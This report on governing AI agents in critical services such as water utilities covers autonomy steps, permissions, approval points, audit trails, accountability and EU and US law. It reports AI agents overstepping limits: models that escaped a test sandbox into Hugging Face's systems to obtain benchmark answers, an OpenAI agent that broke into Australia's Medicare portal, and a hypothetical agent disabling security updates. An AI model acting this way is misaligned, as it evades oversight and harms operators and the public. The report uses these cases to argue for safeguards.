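# Access controls, audit trails and human approval for AI agents that run critical services

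## What changes when an AI agent moves from advising to acting

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans steps and uses tools to act in other systems. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a stock level, sends an email or places an order. Companies that run hospital supply chains, airlines and utilities have used such software to draft and recommend, and some now let it carry out the work as well. Access controls, human approval and audit trails are the usual ways to keep that work within bounds. Organisations designed all three for human staff, before AI existed, so part of the subject is how well they work for agents.

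In an advisory role, an agent recommends or drafts, and a person carries out the action. In an autonomous role, the agent carries out a kind of action without a person approving each instance. The same model may be used in both roles. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, separates perception and reasoning tools, which let an agent read and analyse, from action tools, which let it change things outside itself. An agent without action tools can still mislead the person it advises, but it cannot itself delete a live database, as some agents in real use have done by mistake.

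### Critical services and the systems behind them

A critical service is one whose failure endangers life, safety or the basic working of society. Hospital supply qualifies because surgeons cannot operate without sterile drapes and intravenous fluid. An airline's operations centre decides which crews and aircraft fly which routes, and a bad reassignment can put an exhausted crew in the cockpit. A water utility has to keep the water flowing and disinfected. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, illustrate the distinction by comparing a bank with a water utility. When an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but when a control system fails at a water utility, the pipes may run dry. The comparison somewhat understates the importance of banks, whose payment systems also matter a good deal, but the consequence of failure is the right test, not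 the sophistication of the software. Much of what a critical operator does is not critical by that test, such as sending out a water company's newsletter, which can be a week late.

Most of the computers in such a company are business systems, which handle purchasing, payroll, email and customer accounts. The rest are operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. An error in a business system is at first only a wrong record, and someone can often correct it before anything physical happens. An error in OT moves water or current immediately, and restoring a backup does not undo the physical effects. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their OT. Lee runs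 Dragos, a company that sells OT security, and so has a commercial interest in the warning, though it may well be right. Errors in business systems can also have physical effects if nobody corrects them. For example, a mistake in a purchase order for disinfectant can let the tank run low.

### Five steps of autonomy

How independent an agent should be remains a choice however capable the model is, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues. The paper offers a five-level scale, from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it. A slightly different scale is more useful for a critical service. It starts before the agent has any influence, and it applies to each action class (a group of actions similar enough in possible harm for one rule to govern them) rather than to the whole agent. For example, the same agent may send meter-reading reminders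 by itself but only advise on chemical orders.

| Step | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Decides on live data, with no effect | Work as before, then compare |
| 2. Advising | Recommends or drafts | Decide, and carry out the action themselves |
| 3. Acting after approval | Prepares the action, and carries it out once a person agrees | Approve or refuse each instance |
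| 4. Acting within limits, with later review | Acts alone inside fixed limits | Review finished actions, all of them or a sample |
| 5. Acting with only exceptions reported | Acts alone and reports whatever falls outside the rules | Look at the exceptions |

In steps 4 and 5, the agent has an autonomous role. Step 3 doesn't fit neatly into either the advisory or the autonomous role, because the agent performs the action but cannot start it. Moving an agent up a step requires evidence from the step below.

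Eastmere Water, an invented utility, has nine treatment works that disinfect water with sodium hypochlorite, a liquid source of chlorine. One of the works uses 500 litres a day. When its stock falls to 3,000 litres, the purchasing department orders five units, which have always been 1,000-litre containers. One weekend the supplier changes its catalogue so that a unit is a 100-litre drum. On Monday the agent, working from past orders, decides on five units, which is now 500 litres, or one day's use.

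During shadow running, the mistake appears only as a difference between the agent's figure of five and the fifty ordered by the human buyer, who noticed the new unit. Somebody asks why the figures differ, and Eastmere learns from the mistake without being harmed by it. If the agent is advising, the five appears on the buyer's screen as a suggestion. The buyer still has to open the supplier's page and type in the order, and will probably see the word "drum" there. Buyers copy suggestions too, but the mistake then causes harm only if the buyer also misses it.

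When the agent acts after approval, the buyer no longer types anything. The agent fills in the order, and the buyer sees a screen showing five units of the usual product from the usual supplier, with a button to approve it. Whether the buyer catches the error depends on what else the screen shows and how many such screens the buyer has already approved that morning. Showing the price, for example, would reveal the error because it is far below normal.

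At step 4 the order goes straight out. Eastmere has capped the agent's orders at £5,000, which is a sensible guard against buying too much but doesn't stop this order, because it costs less than the cap. The drums arrive on Wednesday. On Thursday a buyer reviews the week's orders and finds the error. The tank holds four days' stock and delivery takes two days, so Eastmere can recover by placing an urgent order. At a works with a smaller tank, a Thursday review would have come too late.

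At step 5 nobody reviews the order, and none of Eastmere's rules treat a small order from an approved supplier as an exception. The stock system has booked in five full containers, so no reorder follows. The other works buy from the same catalogue, so the mistake can be repeated there. The first sign is a low-level alarm on one tank on Saturday, followed by alarms on others. A storekeeper who expected five tall containers and received five drums might have raised it on Wednesday, but nobody had planned on that as a control. The wrong figure is the same at every step, but at higher steps it takes longer for anyone to look, and the agent can repeat the mistake more times.

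### What permissions, approval points and audit trails can prevent

A permission is a right to use a particular tool or change a particular record. It is the only one of the three controls that can make an action unavailable to an agent. If Eastmere's purchasing agent has no credentials for the dosing controllers, neither a mistake nor a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's email can make it change a dose, unless the software that enforces the permission has a flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described a test in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the solution to the benchmark they were working on. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards for that test.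 Even flawless enforcement doesn't prevent unwise actions that the permissions allow, and the five drums were within the permitted limits.

An approval point holds an action until an authorised person agrees to it. It can stop a bad action that the permissions allow, provided the person has the time and information to see that it is bad. In the interviews with software practitioners behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one participant admitted to often approving an agent's requests without much thought, being "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". This is one person's account, and not a control-room operator's, but the habit will be familiar to most people. The problem gets worse as the number of requests grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action once agents run long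 chains of them, and recommends choosing where to require human decisions according to the risk and reversibility of each action. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing an agent's outputs alone does not reliably catch its errors, so an approver at Eastmere who sees only the finished order may miss them.

An audit trail is a protected record from which others can reconstruct who did what, and on what authority. It makes the review at step 4 possible and would let Eastmere find out within minutes which other works had ordered drums, but it does not stop an action as it happens. It may also deter staff who know that someone will read it, though there is no good reason to count on it deterring software. Many operators may lack a usable trail. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's judgement that most utilities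 would be unable to work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

### The joint guidance of six cyber agencies

Governments have been cautious about AI agents that act. Their main statement is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with five partners: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced the paper's release on 30 April. Its advice has no legal force.

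The agencies sort the risks into five categories, and illustrate them with scenarios, which are invented but easy to recognise.

- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate, because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity.
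- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure set-up. A system may check a permission once at start-up, for instance, and go on relying on the stored answer after circumstances have changed.
- **Behaviour risks** arise when the agent acts in ways its designers did not intend. An agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates in order to avoid reboots.
- **Structural risks** lie in the connections between agents, tools and outside systems, where one agent's false output becomes the next agent's accepted fact.
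- **Accountability risks** appear after the event. If several agents each contributed a little to a wrong payment and the logs are in fragments, nobody can establish which of them, or which design choice, caused it.

The agencies therefore advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". If a task is repetitive, organisations should also consider whether a simpler remedy would do, including dropping the task. The agencies call governance, explicit accountability, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". Until standards and evaluation methods mature, operators should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

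### What operators are already doing

The agencies open the same document by acknowledging that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The American Security Project, a think tank, reports in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) that over half of US government agencies are adopting agents. It lists emergency response, transport, telecommunications, banking and healthcare among the sectors where agents manage complex tasks. In one of the bolder deployments, Amazon's Health AI agent interprets laboratory results, manages appointments and supports prescriptions without a clinician in every routine interaction, according to HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*.

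Utilities appear to use AI for less risky work. Wilden found them using it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) also mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. New York's regulator considered utilities' use of AI significant enough to require reports twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). But forecasts and maintenance rankings are advice, and much of what people call AI in a utility is not an agent. Counts of "AI adoption" are therefore a poor guide to how many agents act.

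Better figures on autonomy exist, but mostly for other kinds of work. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over that period. Downloads don't measure how often agents called the tools. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, and most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, with financial transactions a fast-growing exception.

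*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025, using the five-level scale on which the user at the top level only observes. Agents that companies build on business platforms often run at levels three to five once deployed. On six of those platforms, an event such as an incoming email can start the agent, which then works without human involvement. Four of the 30 products had no documented way for a user to stop them, and twelve offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. These findings describe what the products permit, and a hospital that buys one may enable much less.

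Interviews and surveys suggest that many buyers limit how much an agent does before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The most common sectors were technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), with some systems counted in more than one. Healthcare was much less common. The respondents probably lean towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the data, which end in November 2025, are old for this field.

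Data from the AI developer Anthropic support the same conclusion. In its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 73% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude made these classifications, and the data cover only Anthropic's customers. More tellingly, experienced users let the company's coding agent run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. In effect, they had moved from step 3 towards step 4 without anyone having to decide that they should.

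### Where the agencies and the operators disagree

Read literally, the agencies' advice would rule out some of what operators now do. The agencies can point to immature evaluation methods, and to the patients and water customers who would be harmed by failures they never agreed to risk. Operators can point to speed, since several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reported that agents finished work about ten times faster than people. That matters most where staff are short. Late orders and overtired dispatchers also do harm, so the fair comparison is with the manual process as it actually runs, including on bad days.

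"Low-risk" could describe a sector or an action. If it describes a sector, a hospital's agent should not even reorder gloves. The guidance makes more sense if it describes an action, which would allow the reorder, because the agencies tell organisations to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and to require human approval for high-impact ones. That advice would be odd if agents were never meant to be involved in high-impact actions. By July the Australian Signals Directorate was recommending that organisations begin with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as assurance matures.

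That reading resolves much of the disagreement, but some operators still want step 4 or 5 for actions whose failure could injure someone, while the agencies would require a person's approval. On present evidence, the agencies have the stronger case. The operators' argument depends on the controls working, and there is little reason to assume they will when approvers are hurried and utilities cannot reconstruct what their systems did. At Eastmere, hypochlorite orders should stay at step 3 at least until the limits catch an order that is too small as reliably as one that is too large.

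## Deciding who is accountable and which laws apply

Someone needs the authority to decide that Eastmere's hypochlorite orders stay at step 3, and to keep them there when the purchasing team complains about the delay. So an operator should decide who is accountable for what before it sorts the agent's actions or sets up permissions.

### Three named people

An executive should own the whole risk. At Eastmere this is the operations director, who already answers to the board for the water supply. The chief information officer would be a poor choice, even though the agent is software, because that officer is in no position to judge how much risk of an empty chlorine tank the company should accept.

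Each action class also needs an operational owner, who knows the work, sets the agent's limits and is the person to contact when something goes wrong. For hypochlorite orders this could be the head of purchasing, whose team places the orders, or the treatment manager. Purchasing may object, but the treatment manager is the better choice, because the treatment team has to work with what is ordered and its manager would know at once that 500 litres is one day's use.

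Someone independent must be able to refuse to give the agent more authority, or withdraw the authority it has, without the operations director's agreement. Eastmere gives this power to its head of compliance, who reports to the board's audit committee and whose bonus doesn't depend on what the agent saves.

The authority table records each class of action, how much autonomy the agent has for it, the name of the operational owner who answers for it, and the date that permission expires. Every owner needs a deputy to cover absences. Outside office hours, the duty manager should be able to suspend the agent's authority but not extend it.

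Developers of the most capable AI models have to do something similar under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer has to allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At Eastmere, the board would oversee the risk, and the executive and operational owners would own it. A utility of that size can probably give the other two responsibilities to one person, as long as that person doesn't help to run the agent. The code also requires developers to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. Operators should do the same, because a head of compliance who cannot see the logs or pay for a test has to rely on what the project team reports.

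### Why "the AI did it" does not move responsibility

An agent cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. Air Canada nevertheless argued, in effect, that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim over the chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. In 2024 the British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned advice rather than transactions. Still, it is hard to see why a court would be more lenient towards a company that had equipped an agent to place orders.

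Holding the operator responsible is also practical, because the operator chooses the agent's task, its permissions and the people who approve its actions, and so is best placed to prevent the harm. For the same reason, responsibility should not shift to the buyer who pressed the approve button. If the screen left out the container size, the person who accepted that screen for use is more responsible than the buyer who relied on it.

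Most operators buy an agent from a software vendor, which builds it on a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator, the vendor and the developer should each be accountable for what they control.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's tasks, permissions, limits and approvers | The service to the public, and whatever the agent does with the access it has |
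| Software vendor | The agent's tools, standing instructions, connections and updates | Whether the product works as described, and warning customers of flaws and changes |
| Model developer | The model's training, safeguards and retirement date | Known weaknesses of the model, and warning vendors of incidents and changes |

The order for five drums of hypochlorite involves all three. The model missed the new unit, the vendor's connection to the catalogue may have omitted the container size, and Eastmere had set an upper limit on orders but no lower one. Eastmere might recover some money from the vendor, but a contract can only divide the cost, and Eastmere still has to keep the water disinfected in the meantime.

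### What the contract has to secure

**Access to logs.** Much of the evidence about an agent's actions is stored on the vendor's computers. The operator needs a right to export it in a form its staff can read, during the contract and for some years afterwards. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, the six agencies' guidance suggests merging the logs of individual agents into one human-readable log for the whole system. A vendor that has not built this will find it expensive to add after an accident.

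**Notice of model changes.** If Eastmere's agent performs well in shadow running in March and the vendor moves it to a newer model in June, the newer model may well be better on average, but Eastmere's evidence is about the old one. Thirty days' notice, with the right to stay on the old version while testing the new one, would usually be enough. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the vendor should give notice of them the same day. The clause should also cover changes to the agent's standing instructions and tools, which can alter its behaviour as much as a new model does. The agencies recommend using only third-party components from an approved list, and the contract is a good place for that list.

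**The right to disable features.** Vendors add functions in routine updates. These should be off by default, and the operator should be able to turn off any tool without losing the rest of the product or its support. Buyers shouldn't assume a product allows this, since some don't even document a way to stop the agent.

The contract should require the vendor to report security breaches, harmful actions and serious malfunctions, including those at other customers that could also happen to this customer. It should specify the deadline for reporting, the event from which the deadline is counted, and who receives the report.

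An operator rarely has a contract with the model developer, so the vendor has to obtain matching terms from the developer and pass them on to the operator. A small utility has little bargaining power. It can buy jointly with others or look for a more accommodating vendor, and if neither works, it can keep the agent in an advisory role.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run its own instructions on the server. It retrieved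 public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the agent ran on an internal model in training, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

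OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice and at least four more to tell anyone in the government, and the news then took over a week to reach the top of the government. Each delay needs a different remedy. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward to mid-August. It would not have shortened the first delay, which was a failure of monitoring, or the last, which happened at the inbox. To prevent the last delay, OpenAI and the government need to agree on a contact who answers at any hour.

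The four-week delay is the best argument for setting a reporting deadline in advance. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it meant to finish investigating and then report in full. The company now accepts that it should have shared its early findings before then. Any company in this position will understandably want to get the facts straight first, and will also have less creditable reasons to wait. A deadline that runs from the first suspicion of an incident removes that choice. Eastmere's contract could require the vendor to phone Eastmere's control room within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, send the known facts in writing within 72 hours, and provide updates until the investigation ends.

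However, a contract would not have protected Services Australia, because the agent was not working for it. Only law can create a duty to notify an organization that has no contract with the agent's operator.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including articles on logging and human oversight. For infrastructure, this category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. (Eastmere pays in pounds, and a British utility serving only British customers would normally be outside the Act. Imagine a twin in Ireland.)

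The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define "safety component" narrowly, as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of injury or damage. This excludes systems that only inform, organise or optimise, and those used solely for cybersecurity. A member state must also have designated the operator as a critical entity under the EU's directive on the resilience of such entities. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same software can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

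| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Sensing pressure in a monitoring system; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of likely outages |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
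| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Handling trouble tickets; predicting network load |

Most agents that operators are now buying probably fall outside the list, because ordering supplies, scheduling repairs and answering customers are not protective functions. Eastmere's purchasing agent is probably outside it too, even though a wrong order can leave a works without disinfectant. A hospital supply chain and an airline's operations centre are not on the infrastructure list. However, AI in a regulated product such as an aircraft can be high-risk by another route, and an agent that assigns crews needs checking against the Act's separate heading on employment.

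An agent that sets the chlorine dose is harder to classify, because a bad dose endangers people but doesn't damage the pipes, and the draft's test focuses on physical integrity. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes systems whose failure would endanger health or property, whatever their purpose. On that reading, a dosing agent is clearly covered. The draft's electricity examples are also hard to reconcile. Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load is high-risk, while warning the control room of a likely outage is not, though such a warning also supports decisions about load. An operator with a borderline system would do better to treat it as high-risk than to rely on the draft.

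According to the European Commission's draft, adding a human approver does not take a system off the high-risk list, because classification depends on the system's purpose. Splitting the work among several agents does not change the classification either, because the draft treats agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. A backup that would prevent the harm does count in the operator's favour. This makes some sense, but it could let an operator escape the rules by pointing to a manual process that nobody has practised for years.

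An operator can also take on a vendor's duties by accident. The Act places most obligations on the "provider", usually the vendor, and fewer on the "deployer", usually the operator. But a company that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider. An engineer could cause this by connecting an office assistant to the pressure controls.

These duties do not apply yet. Those for the infrastructure list were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation was adopted on 29 June 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards for demonstrating compliance. By October, only one had appeared, on quality management, according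 to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

Systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor's switch to a new model might count as such a change, which is another reason to insist on notice. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be law, but Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects regulators to start from it. In the meantime, an operator can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchasing terms, and the draft notes that this need not reveal whether the operator is a designated critical entity.

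### NIS2 and the duties of management

The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, matters more to most operators today. It dates from 2022 and is implemented through national laws, so details vary by country. It covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and waste water, among other sectors, and mostly applies to medium-sized and large organisations. It applies whether or not an agent is a safety component.

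Article 20 of the directive requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must ensure that this body can be held liable for infringements. A board therefore can't leave an agent with access to important systems entirely to the IT department. The required measures include supplier security, so the operator can cite the directive when asking a vendor for the contract terms above.

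NIS2 also requires the organisation to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. For the more important class of organisations, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the directive is about the security of networks and information, so an attacker hijacking Eastmere's agent would count as an incident, but an honest mistake about drums might not.

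### Guidance and binding rules in the United States

Federal documents on AI in infrastructure are mostly voluntary. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, reviews them in HSToday. The Department of Homeland Security published a framework in November 2024 that divides responsibilities among five kinds of organisation across 16 infrastructure sectors. CISA and its foreign partners added guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025, and the six agencies' paper on AI agents followed in 2026. An operator that ignores all three breaks no law, although a court or an insurer might later ask why it ignored them.

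The binding federal rules are mostly older and have no provisions specific to agents. Mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid govern who and what may access its control systems, and utilities can face large fines for violations. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their operations, including their computer systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. Hospitals must protect patient data under federal security rules. The existing rules apply to an agent that accesses any of these systems, but Ewbank notes that the hospital rules, for one, do not address the decisions an agent makes.

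States have begun to fill the gap with light requirements. New York only requires utilities to report their use of AI. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) goes further on paper. When a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls an infrastructure facility, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law.

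The duty is weak. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, and the act contains no penalty. The duty applies only to AI that makes, or substantially contributes to, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The act exempts technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy, which probably excludes most advisory agents and might exclude some that take actions. Legislators also removed a stricter requirement from the original bill. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.

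### Whether minimum requirements should be mandatory

Ewbank wants the federal government to replace voluntary guidance with mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure. Operators would need protection against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, a documented way for people to override consequential decisions, logs of all autonomous actions, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent. Sector regulators would then set more specific standards. Ewbank argues that companies are deploying agents faster than voluntary frameworks can keep up. Competition is another reason, since an operator that pays for good controls has higher costs than one that doesn't, and patients and water customers can rarely tell them apart.

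Opponents can point to the EU, which wrote detailed duties before the standards existed, found that companies could not show compliance, and had to postpone them. Rules written today may also lock in controls that suit the agents of 2026 but not those of 2028. The cost would fall most heavily on small utilities, which might respond by producing paperwork instead of real controls, or by giving up an agent that would have made fewer mistakes than an overworked buyer. Montana's legislators also argued, on grounds of liberty, that government should restrict the private use of computers only where this is demonstrably necessary. But their act counts risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling public interest.

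The objections apply much more strongly to a long rulebook than to a short list of rules. NIS2's 24-hour warning requirement did not depend on an AI standard, and an operator can keep logs and name an accountable person with the technology it already has. The best candidate for a legal minimum may be the clause that Montana deleted. A utility can show that it can switch the agent off and run the works by hand by doing so once or twice a year in front of an inspector.

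## Sorting the agent's possible actions by the harm they could do

The treatment manager can take responsibility for hypochlorite orders only if Eastmere knows what else the agent could do with the same tools. So the utility needs to list the agent's possible actions before permitting any of them. It should base the list on the tools and the logins they use, because the project plan describes only what people want the agent to do.

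### Listing what the tools allow

Suppose Eastmere buys a connector to its maintenance system so that the agent can draft work orders. The connector may also let the agent issue and delete orders and change how often a pump is due for service. Nobody intends the agent to change service intervals, but a misread or malicious instruction could lead it to, so the list of possible actions has to include this. If the agent can run code, the list also has to include whatever code could do with the agent's login. If it can call a second agent, the list has to include that agent's actions too.

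Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, listed 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They sorted the tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Most had no effect, but of the 203 that could change something, they rated 115 as irreversible. It is easy to miss details when rating tools. An AI assistant that helped with the review, for example, rated a browser's search function as harmless, overlooking an option that saves the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi treat any function missing from their list as irreversible, a sensible default for a utility too.

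Suppliers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but an operator shouldn't rely on these labels. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes, the results differed from their ratings for 118 of 481 tools. Following the labels would have allowed the agent to act alone with 20 tools that they had rated as requiring approval. Their ratings are drafts, though. Sufi later re-rated 148 tools with AI help and matched the draft for only 75, mostly choosing a stricter class for the rest. Careful people evidently disagree about these ratings, so at Eastmere the operational owner and a control engineer should score the list separately and then discuss the differences.

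Each installation of an agent needs its own list of possible actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft scheme for banks, assesses the model version, tools and login together, because the same agent poses a different risk with a read-only login to a test system than with a login to the live one. Operators should therefore review the list whenever the agent gets a new tool or a login with wider access.

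### Four scores for each action

Eastmere scores each action from 1 to 4 in four ways, on the assumption that the agent acts alone and gets it wrong.

| Score | Severity | Reversibility of the harm | When someone notices | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial | Nothing to undo, or staff can undo it all | Before any harm could follow | One record or job |
| 2 | Extra cost or a delayed job | Staff can put it right at a known cost | With plenty of time to correct it | One works and its customers |
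| 3 | Interrupted water supply | Needs major repairs or outside help | With barely enough time | Several works |
| 4 | Illness, injury or death | Permanent | After the harm has begun | Eastmere's whole area |

The third score compares two speeds, because a week's delay is harmless for some errors and disastrous for others. Adding a human approver doesn't lower any of the scores. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorises it.

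Eastmere is considering six actions for its agent.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Noticing | Reach | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sensor history | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drafting a work order | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Scheduling pump maintenance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buying treatment chemicals | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Changing a pump setting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
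| Changing the chlorine dose | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Reading data changes nothing, as long as the agent reads a copy kept outside the control network. Drafting an order only saves the draft, and issuing the order is a separate action. The scheduling tool can move a service only within the maker's recommended interval. Without that limit, the agent could keep postponing the service, and a pump might run for months without being serviced before anyone noticed.

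If a chemical order is too small, a tank can run empty, and a works without disinfectant has to stop supplying water. An urgent order would fix this, but if nobody had reviewed the order for five drums, Saturday's alarm would have left barely enough time for an urgent order. A sudden change in pump speed can burst a main that several works share. The wrong chlorine dose can make people ill, and the works cannot recall water that customers have drunk. However, the chlorine monitor normally catches a bad dose while the water is still in the works' own tank.

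### Why the worst score sets the class

Averaging the scores makes the chlorine dose look no more dangerous than a pump setting, because its good score for quick detection offsets its score for permanent harm. But the monitor will sometimes be faulty, and the harm will still be permanent when it is. Averaging also treats the scores as measurements when they are only ranks, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2.

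Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle to whole agents, denying a certificate to any agent that fails even one safety minimum, however good its average performance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, similarly allows an action full autonomy only if its consequences are minor, people can undo it quickly, an independent check can verify it and attackers cannot easily influence it. The framework treats reversibility as the most important criterion because an error that people can undo is only a setback. It adds that physical systems need separate treatment because reversal is often impossible there, which gives a water utility good reason to score severity separately.

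The main drawback of using the worst score is that an action with one bad score gets the same treatment as an action with four, so too many actions wait for approval by people who are already hurried. The remedy is to keep the rule but split the action into narrower ones. Eastmere can define a routine hypochlorite order as one from the usual supplier, for 4,000 to 6,000 litres, with no other order in the past week. An order for five drums comes to 500 litres, so it falls outside the definition. The worst a routine order is likely to do is cost some money, so it scores 2, while every other order keeps its 3.

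Waghmare and Sufi recommend that such an exception describe the safe form exactly, rather than just exclude forms that look dangerous. If information is missing, the stricter class applies, so an order whose container size isn't in the catalogue would not count as routine.

### Actions that are harmful only in combination

Two actions that are reasonable separately can be harmful together. One of Eastmere's works has a duty pump and a standby pump, and the agent books the standby pump for a service on Tuesday. That day the duty pump starts to vibrate, so the agent slows it down to protect the bearings. With no standby pump to make up the difference, the pressure in the mains falls, and contaminated groundwater can seep in through cracks and make people ill. The actions' separate scores of 2 and 3 don't account for this combined risk.

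Checking every combination of functions is impractical, since 40 functions make 780 pairs, even before counting sequences of three. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described by the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas in a 2018 handbook, works backwards from the harm instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. STPA can find such accidents because it looks for failures of control.

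The method has four steps:

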